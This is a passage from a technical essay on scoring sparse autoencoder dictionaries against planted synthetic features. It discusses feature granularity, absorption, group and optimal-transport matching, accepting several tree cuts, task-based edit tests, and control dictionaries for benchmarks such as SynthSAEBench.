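| Matching pursuit reconstructs well but scores poorly on feature quality | Depends on overlap between directions |
| Supervised probes detect features better than latents do | The probes learn from labels for whatever list the builder chose |
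| Raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision | More firing catches more occurrences of a feature and adds more false alarms at any level |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well | The two designs have no known difference in the level they favour |

Together, the patterns are good evidence that the benchmark captures some of the difficulties of training on real activations, but much weaker evidence that its particular trees are realistic. The general ranking of designs was the same with four-level and seven-level trees, so reproducing that ranking doesn't show which tree is closer to a language model.

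The builders also knew about the patterns beforehand. That does not mean they tuned the generator to produce them, but a successful prediction about an untested design would be more convincing.

The settings that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched to real models do not determine granularity either. They matched the average length of the activations to a layer of Pythia-160M and chose an overlap that seemed plausible for Gemma 2 2B. Overlap depends mainly on the number of dimensions and very little on the number of features. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, ten million random directions would have an average nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.11, and a billion would have about 0.13. A model with broad features would therefore have almost the same overlap as one with a hundred times as many narrow features.

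### When a network merges features

All four defences assume that the generating list is the right target. Shi and colleagues question this assumption where a network lies between the features and the activations, because a dictionary can differ from the list of input features and still correctly describe how the network merges them.

They mention a small case that makes the point precisely. When a toy network has to store two features in one dimension, and both are important and often present, it can give them the same weight, about $1/\sqrt{2}$. Its activation is then

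$$a = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the values of the two features. One latent reconstructs this activation perfectly and fires whenever either feature is present. If each feature is independently present in half the samples, the latent has a recall of 1 and a precision of two thirds as a detector of either one, for an F1 of 0.8. The lower score reflects what the network did with its inputs, and a better autoencoder could not separate the features, because the activation no longer contains the information needed to do so.

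This cannot happen in SynthSAEBench, whose generator adds the planted directions straight into the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could therefore reply that their data has no network to describe, only the generating list. That is a fair answer, but it limits what the score can show. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, from being able to read it from the activations to explaining how the network computes with it. A recovery score on synthetic activations can support the claim that a method identified the generating directions, but not claims about how a network uses them.

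More samples would not distinguish the two models with identical animal activations, because the models differ in what happens after the activations. The first has a neuron that responds to the "animal" direction, while the second has one neuron for each kind of input. We can tell them apart by removing the "animal" direction from the activations for a dog input. The first model's neuron then falls from 1 to 0, while in the second model the "dog" neuron stays at 1 and the others stay at 0.

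Shi and colleagues describe a mathematical result by Liu (2026) that uses intervention in a similar way. Liu considers a function that adds up the responses of many units, each responding to one direction in the input. Under certain conditions, someone who can choose the inputs and observe the outputs can recover the directions, even when there are more directions than dimensions and the outputs are noisy. But someone training a sparse autoencoder usually has only a sample of activations the model happened to produce.

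A testbed could provide the missing evidence by planting a computation as well as a list of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention a possible starting point in InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024), a set of semi-synthetic transformers for testing methods that look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. They note that it does not apply directly to sparse autoencoders. But a network with a known circuit has later layers that read some directions and ignore others. One could build two networks with the same activations at one layer, make one read "animal" and the other read each kind of animal separately, and score a dictionary against the units each network uses. The builder would still choose the computation, but others could check the resulting units by intervening on the network.

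Ordinary training also produces a network with real computation, but its units are less certain. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) on transformers trained to predict moves in chess and Othello. Probes can check whether the model represents known properties of the board. For 6 of 15 concepts related to chess strategy, even the probes had an F1 below 0.95, and dictionaries did worst on the same concepts. A low score on these concepts may mean that the model represents them poorly, which a planted list of directions would never reveal. The rules of chess also don't determine whether the model treats "a knight on F3" as one unit or as a combination of piece and square.

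### Bugs, rankings and predictions

Whether a planted list is fair depends on how researchers use the score. The list is most useful for finding bugs, because many faults are faults at any level of detail. A latent that fires on dogs but adds the direction for "teapot" is wrong under every reasonable list. Known features also helped Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that matching pursuit improves its reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps. On a language model, they could have seen the good reconstruction and poor benchmark results but could not have varied the overlap to find the cause.

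Finding bugs in a method often means comparing it with a modified version of itself, which reduces the problem of granularity. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso improved the nested design's scores at low L0 with a new term for reviving latents. Both versions used the same nested prefixes, so a shift in the preferred level of detail probably doesn't explain the improvement. A change to the prefixes would be harder to judge, because it could raise the score just by fitting the planted tree better.

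Ranking different designs requires the stronger assumption that the score penalises them equally. This is reasonable for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, since both use the ordinary reconstruction error and there is no obvious reason to expect them to favour different levels of granularity. It is less reasonable for BatchTopK and the nested design, because nesting is meant to change how the dictionary divides general and specific features. The nested design's lead on SynthSAEBench shows that it comes closer to this kind of planted hierarchy. Calling it more correct requires evidence that real models divide features the same way, such as the experiment on the word "short".

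A method can be better at recovering planted features without being better on real language model activations. For example, TopK's advantage on the flat testbed of Korznikov and colleagues did not carry over to a language model. However, the nested design and matching pursuit show similar strengths and weaknesses on SynthSAEBench and on real models. Large differences between designs may therefore carry over when the generator includes the relevant structure.

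Small differences are much harder to check, because the metrics for real models are noisy. Chanin compared how different metrics ranked the same dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B. For four dictionaries that differed substantially in design or sparsity, the average correlation between rankings was 0.44. For four nested variants that differed only in their number of levels, it was 0.08, and on several metrics the best variant was different for each of the three training seeds. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured only reconstruction.

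## Scores that accept more than one level of detail

To fairly rank designs that divide general and specific features differently, researchers need a score that does not drop merely because a dictionary's level of detail differs from the testbed builder's. They can match latents in groups, divide each planted feature among several latents, accept several lists of features as correct, or measure how useful a dictionary is for a task. Each of these changes also raises the scores of some bad dictionaries.

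### Groups of latents

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, compared a score for single latents with a score for groups of latents. Their chess and Othello models receive only the moves, as text, but linear probes can recover the board state from the activations. This gave the researchers a ready-made list of properties to look for. For chess, the list has 768 entries, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

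Their score for single latents is coverage. For each property $g$ in the list $G$, it takes the F1 score of the latent that detects $g$ best, then averages:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\;\max_j\; F_1(f_j, g).$$

The group score is board reconstruction, which takes three steps:

1. On 1,000 games, find every property that each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. On another 1,000 games, predict that a property holds whenever at least one of its latents fires.
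3. Calculate the F1 score of each predicted board and average over boards.

The best results were:

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Dictionaries for a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

To see what grouping corrects, suppose we add to the animal example some sentences that mention no animal, so that "animal" is not true of every input. All three flattened latents have perfect precision for "animal", and as a group they find every animal.

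| | Planted | Flattened | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Reconstruction, averaged over animal inputs | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |

Here the group score removes the penalty for flattening but keeps one for the broad latent, which cannot tell dogs from birds.

In chess, splitting accounts for only part of the gap between 0.48 and 0.85. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap to the many latents that detect a configuration of squares, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Such a latent, a composition like "blue square", has high precision for both pieces but misses most boards that have only one of them, so it helps reconstruction much more than coverage. Coverage also counts a queen on an unusual square as much as a pawn on e4, while reconstruction is averaged over boards, so common placements dominate it.

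Grouping can even lower a score. When dictionaries were tested on whether the player to move could give check, the best coverage score was 0.54 but the best reconstruction score was only 0.27, because few latents reached the required precision. Even the coverage score was barely above the 0.52 reached by dictionaries for a model with random weights. When the test was whether the player still has a queen, the random model's dictionaries scored 0.95 on reconstruction, against 0.97 for the trained model's. Queens tend to disappear as a game goes on, and even a model with random weights preserves information about how far the game has gone.

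A similar shortcut affects the board itself. Early in a game most pieces are still on their starting squares, so the position in the text reveals much of the board. The published scores exclude those pieces. When Karvonen and colleagues included them, a dictionary for the model's first layer, which contains little information about the board, scored 0.52 instead of 0.01.

The rule also doesn't limit the size of a group. The ten or more position latents that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 each fired on sentences with one position value. If their precision is high enough and they cover all the sentences together, the group gets a perfect score, even though nobody can say what any of them means. Grouping therefore scores an arbitrary split the same way as a split between letters and digits.

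### Small groups and changed images

A cap on group size limits this problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) allowed at most three latents per concept in its main comparison. The study covered dictionaries for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and used photographs that people had labelled with objects or with details such as a bird's breast pattern. Its procedure picks the latent that best matches a concept, sets aside the images that latent accounts for, and looks for another latent to match the rest. It stops when a new latent no longer improves the group's F1 score.

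With this cap, a clean ten-way split has a recall of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.46. Its best single latent has an F1 of 0.18, and an unlimited group has an F1 of 1. But the cap is also a choice of granularity. In a fully flattened SynthSAEBench tree, only a group of all 85 latents detects the root on every sample.

Both methods count a group as active when any of its latents fires. This works for a general concept divided among several latents, but detecting a specific concept may require several latents to fire at once. Suppose the builder plants the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, and the dictionary has one latent for each colour and one for each shape. The "blue" latent detects blue squares with an F1 of 0.5. Adding the "square" latent to the group lowers this to 0.33, because the group then fires on anything blue or square. Requiring both latents to fire would detect blue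 squares perfectly.

Makelov and colleagues combine properties instead of latents. They compare each latent with single attribute values, with a name in a particular position, and with sets of up to 10 names (30 for dictionaries trained on general web text), so a latent for a group of names can get full credit. But there are a great many possible sets, and Makelov and colleagues point out that the highest-scoring interpretation of any latent is the set of inputs on which it fires. An interpretation must also be simple, which is harder to define.

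Larger dictionaries have another advantage under group scoring, because they offer more candidates and so more accidental matches. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained dictionary. After this correction, groups of up to three latents still consistently score higher than single latents across four designs.

To check whether the groups responded to the concepts themselves, the researchers used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, such as making a bird's plain breast spotted. A good group should start firing when its concept is added and stop when the concept is removed. For TopK dictionaries on bird photographs, the matching score rose with width up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edited images peaked at a smaller width and then fell sharply. Some of the apparent improvement from wider dictionaries therefore came from latents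 that fired alongside a concept without detecting it. A planted testbed makes this check much easier, because the builder can switch off one feature without changing the rest of the sample.

### Matching by optimal transport

Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another, to compare whole dictionaries. The material here is activation energy. Each latent's share is its average squared activation divided by the total for its dictionary:

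$$a_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}{\sum_l \mathbb{E}[f_l^2]}.$$

Latents that fire often or strongly have large shares. A transport plan $P$ divides the energy of every latent in one dictionary among the latents of the other, so that each receives exactly its own share $b_k$. The method chooses the plan with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_P \sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\, c_{jk}, \qquad \sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \qquad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k.$$

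The cost is $c_{jk} = 2(1-\rho(j,k))$, where $\rho$ is the firing similarity defined earlier. This cost is 0 for latents whose values are always proportional and 2 for latents that never fire together. In practice, Suvorikova and colleagues add a term that spreads the energy more widely and makes the best plan unique.

Suppose a general latent splits into two with the same direction, each taking half of its energy on separate inputs. The plan has to send half of the energy to each part, so it shows the split correctly. But the firing similarity between the original latent and either half is $1/\sqrt{2}$, which makes the total cost

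$$2 - 2\sqrt{\tfrac12} \approx 0.59.$$

The two halves add up to exactly the original latent, but the total still registers a difference. For an equal split into ten, the total is 1.37, which is closer to the value for an unrelated latent than to the value for a perfect match.

One could instead count any pair with a cost up to 0.59 as a match. That would accept both halves, but also a latent that fires on all the right inputs and just as many wrong ones, because its firing similarity is also $1/\sqrt{2}$. The plan can still distinguish the two cases. The latent with false alarms has twice the original's energy, so the original can supply only half of it. Suvorikova and colleagues give a similar example from a small model trained on children's stories, where two latents from different training runs both fired on "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the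 second, but this was only 54.76% of the energy the second received.

Their result on absorption is that, for one general and one specific latent, the plan sends the absorbed share of the general latent's energy to the latent that absorbed it. The same happens with the animals. The table shows the cheapest plan from the planted to the flattened set, without the spreading term:

| Planted latent and its share | To "animal alone" | To flattened "dog" | To flattened "bird" |
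|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal", 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Dog", 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "Bird", 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Each flattened latent receives a third of the "animal" energy, which matches how flattening divides the feature. The total cost is 0.51, all from the top row. The broad "animal" latent, which loses the difference between dogs and birds, has a lower cost of 0.34. A description that leaves out information therefore ranks above one that keeps all of it. One reason is that the method compares shares of energy, so the broad dictionary's lower overall energy does not affect the cost.

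The order reverses if the cost depends on direction instead of firing. With $2(1-\cos)$ as the cost, the flattened set is 0.47 from the planted set, and the broad latent is 0.80 from it. A clean split would be at a distance of 0, because its parts all point the same way. Suvorikova and colleagues allow both kinds of cost and stress that any correspondence holds only under the chosen cost.

Their experiments compare dictionaries from different random seeds, and none compares a dictionary with planted features, but they show a problem that would matter in a testbed. In three language models at two dictionary widths, the latents that held about 10% of the energy accounted for 28 to 40% of the transport cost. Weighting by energy gives common, strong features the most influence, while much of the disagreement between dictionaries involves weak or rare ones. In SynthSAEBench-16k, the most common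 feature would have roughly a thousand times the weight of the rarest, so a dictionary could lose many specific features with little effect on its score.

Transport is therefore more useful for diagnosis than for ranking. The transport plan can show which latents received a planted feature's energy, and a builder can report how much of it went to a chosen group.

### Accepting several cuts through a tree

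A more direct remedy is to decide in advance which descriptions are correct and score a dictionary against the nearest one. For a planted tree, the natural candidates are its cuts. A cut picks features so that every path from the root to the bottom passes through exactly one of them. A builder could cut the animal tree at "animal", which gives the broad description, or lower down, at "dog", "bird" and "any other animal", which gives the flattened one. The builder would also accept the planted list, in which all levels are active together.

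No published testbed appears to score dictionaries this way, so what follows is a proposal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plant whole trees but compare latents with individual features. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues note in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) that comparisons with known hierarchies have typically used small synthetic data sets. Their tests need no planted tree. One measures how often a parent latent fires when its child does, and another measures how often at least one child fires when its parent does.

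Those tests reward a dictionary for having several consistent levels at once, but they don't accept every valid level. If we call "animal alone" the parent of the flattened "dog" and "bird" latents, the flattened set scores 0 on both tests, while the planted set scores 1 on the first and 0.67 on the second. The difference is intentional, because Grandien and colleagues treat absorption as a fault.

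The next table scores the animal dictionaries against each accepted list. It uses MCC but divides by the length of the longer list, so a single latent cannot get a perfect score against a list of three.

| Dictionary | Against planted | Against flattened | Against broad | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Flattened | 0.80 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Broad, clean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
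| Broad, hedged | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The planted and flattened sets now tie, as they should if they only have to reconstruct the inputs. The clean "animal" latent also gets a perfect score, although it leaves 40% of the squared length unexplained. The hedged latent scores almost as high, and so would an "animal" latent that mixed in "teapot" at about half the weight of "animal". A high score against the nearest list can therefore reflect a coarse description, a partly wrong one, or both.

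The danger grows with the number of accepted lists. Suppose we add sentences about teapots as a fourth kind of input and accept a latent for any group of kinds. There are 15 such groups. Any latent that fires consistently on at least one kind matches one of them perfectly, even a latent for "dog or teapot". Cuts are stricter because each group has to be a branch of the tree.

Researchers who divide images into regions have met the same problem. *Quantifying the Consistency and Characterizing the Confidence of Coronal Holes* (2023), a study of dark regions on the Sun, describes an error measure that Martin and colleagues introduced in 2001 because people divide the same picture in more or less detail. For pixel $i$, it compares the regions $R_1$ and $R_2$ that contain the pixel in two divisions of the image:

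$$E_i = \frac{|R_1 \setminus R_2|}{|R_1|}.$$

The numerator counts the pixels of $R_1$ that lie outside $R_2$, so the error is zero whenever $R_1$ lies inside $R_2$. The score therefore accepts any finer division, even a useless one. If every pixel is its own region, the error is zero against every other division of the image. The equivalent in a dictionary would be a separate latent for every training sample.

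One safeguard is to count how many parts a match requires. *Assessing hierarchies by their consistent segmentations* (2022) evaluates a hierarchy of image regions by how few of its parts are needed to describe a given division of the image, because almost any hierarchy can describe it with enough small parts. A testbed could likewise report how many latents a dictionary uses to represent each planted feature. Description length similarly penalizes every latent that might fire.

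Scoring against all the cuts is feasible even for large trees, because a program would not have to list them. Ignoring paths that stop early, a SynthSAEBench tree with 85 features has 83,522 cuts, and 128 such trees have about $10^{630}$ combinations of cuts. The program could instead assign each latent to a tree and find that tree's best cut from the bottom up, comparing each feature with the best cuts of its branches.

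A builder could also report a curve instead of a single best score. For the SynthSAEBench trees, the builder could train each method at several widths and measure the variance it explains and how well it recovers the top level, the top two, the top three and all four. If one method is ahead at every width and level, the choice of level does not affect the ranking. If the curves cross, the methods suit different levels of detail, which a single score would not show. However, these four sets of features all come from the same planted code, so a flattened dictionary would still need its own accepted lists.

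### Scoring by effect on a task

A task can set the level of detail in place of a list. If someone wants to detect any mention of an animal, a dictionary that can't tell dogs from birds is good enough. Makelov and colleagues designed such tests for GPT-2's task of completing a sentence with the right name. The tests ask three things:

- **Sufficiency and necessity:** Does the model still do the task when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation, and does it fail when only the part the dictionary missed is left?
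- **Control:** Can one change an attribute by removing and adding a few latents?
- **Interpretation:** Do the latents correspond to simple combinations of the attributes, and do those latents affect the model's answer as expected?

The control test depends least on how a dictionary divides the attributes. For each sentence, Makelov and colleagues take a second sentence that differs only in the attribute they want to change. They then search for at most $k$ latents to remove from the first sentence's activation or add from the second's, to bring the first activation as close as possible to the second. The search runs separately for each sentence, so it can use different latents each time. An attribute split into ten latents is therefore no harder to edit than one captured by a single latent, if only one of the ten fires on a given sentence.

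The same test on the animals shows how the task determines the best level. The table gives the number of latents to change for an exact edit:

| Edit | Planted | Flattened | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dog into a bird | 2 | 2 | Not possible |
| Turn a dog into an unspecified animal | 1 | 2 | Not possible |
| Remove a dog completely | 2 | 1 | Not possible |
| Remove only the "animal" direction from a dog | 1 | Not possible | 1 |

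Neither the planted nor the flattened set is better for every edit. The last row matters if a later layer reads "animal" on its own. But if the only goal is to stop that layer from detecting an animal, removing "dog" as well does no harm, and this takes only one change in any of the three dictionaries.

In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues compared editing 2, 4 or 6 latents with swapping the average vectors for the attribute values. With autoencoders trained on sentences from the task, they could edit position and, to a small extent, the name to predict. With autoencoders trained on general web text, they often had to change 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect. Success with a large edit is weak evidence, because replacing the whole activation always works. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

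Autoencoders whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse on the same test than ordinary autoencoders trained on the task, so learning the directions helped. But the ones with random directions did about as well as the autoencoders trained on web text. So a test that tolerates unfamiliar latents can still detect a lack of useful learning, as long as someone also runs it on autoencoders with random directions for comparison.

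The builder still influences the score after choosing a task, because people choose the attributes. Makelov and colleagues compare this risk to judging a fish by how well it climbs trees. A dictionary can also pass the control test with latents that nobody understands, which is fine for steering a model but not for explaining it. For synthetic activations, the builder also has to supply the task.

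Effects on a task can be a poor measure for practical reasons. The two SAEBench metrics that failed Chanin's audit, SCR and TPP, both work by switching off latents. Chanin ran the tests five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, with a new random seed each time. With 50 latents switched off, the standard deviation of TPP was 23% of its average, compared with 0.2% for RAVEL's main score. That much noise could easily hide a difference between two levels of detail.

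### Controls

Testing a new score first on dictionaries built with known faults or a known level of detail shows which differences do not affect the score. Random dictionaries are the simplest case. Chanin used one with random weights and another whose firing threshold was adjusted to give an L0 of about 25, since a dictionary that fires too often or too rarely is easy to recognise. A dictionary with random decoder directions and a trained encoder is a harder test, and Shi and colleagues point to work in which similar dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones. For real models, the chess study adds a dictionary trained on a model with random weights.

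A useful set for a testbed with planted trees would be:

| Control | How to make it | What a suitable score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary | Draw random directions and match L0 | Stay near its chance level at every width |
| Shuffled decoder | Give each latent of an oracle another latent's direction | Fall sharply if the score is meant to check reconstruction |
| Oracles at several levels | Build the planted, flattened and broad descriptions exactly | Treat the planted and flattened ones equally if both count as correct, and show what the broad one leaves out |
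| Absorbed dictionary | Silence a general latent on some special cases and add its direction to theirs | Change steadily with the amount of absorption, or stay level if absorption is acceptable |
| Merged dictionary | Replace two features with one latent | Accept siblings more readily than unrelated features |
| Split dictionary | Replace one latent with several | Accept a split along planted children more readily than a random one |

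Chanin's audit included a shuffled decoder, one exact oracle and questions about features outside the dictionaries' expected range. At its usual setting, TPP's correlation with MCC was 0.42 on the features outside that range and $-0.03$ on the features it should have measured, a clear sign that something else was driving the score. An oracle at one level cannot show whether a score is fair to other levels, so the flattened and broad oracles are the most important additions.

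Merged and split dictionaries are most useful in pairs, where one merge or split is meaningful and the other is arbitrary. If the feature directions are at right angles, a latent halfway between "dog" and "bird" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, and so does one halfway between "dog" and "teapot". MCC gives both latents the same score, although only the first could represent a broader category. Similarly, an "animal" latent can be split by species or by a coin toss for each sentence. An unlimited group score gives both splits the maximum score, but only the split by species gives the user information about the animals.
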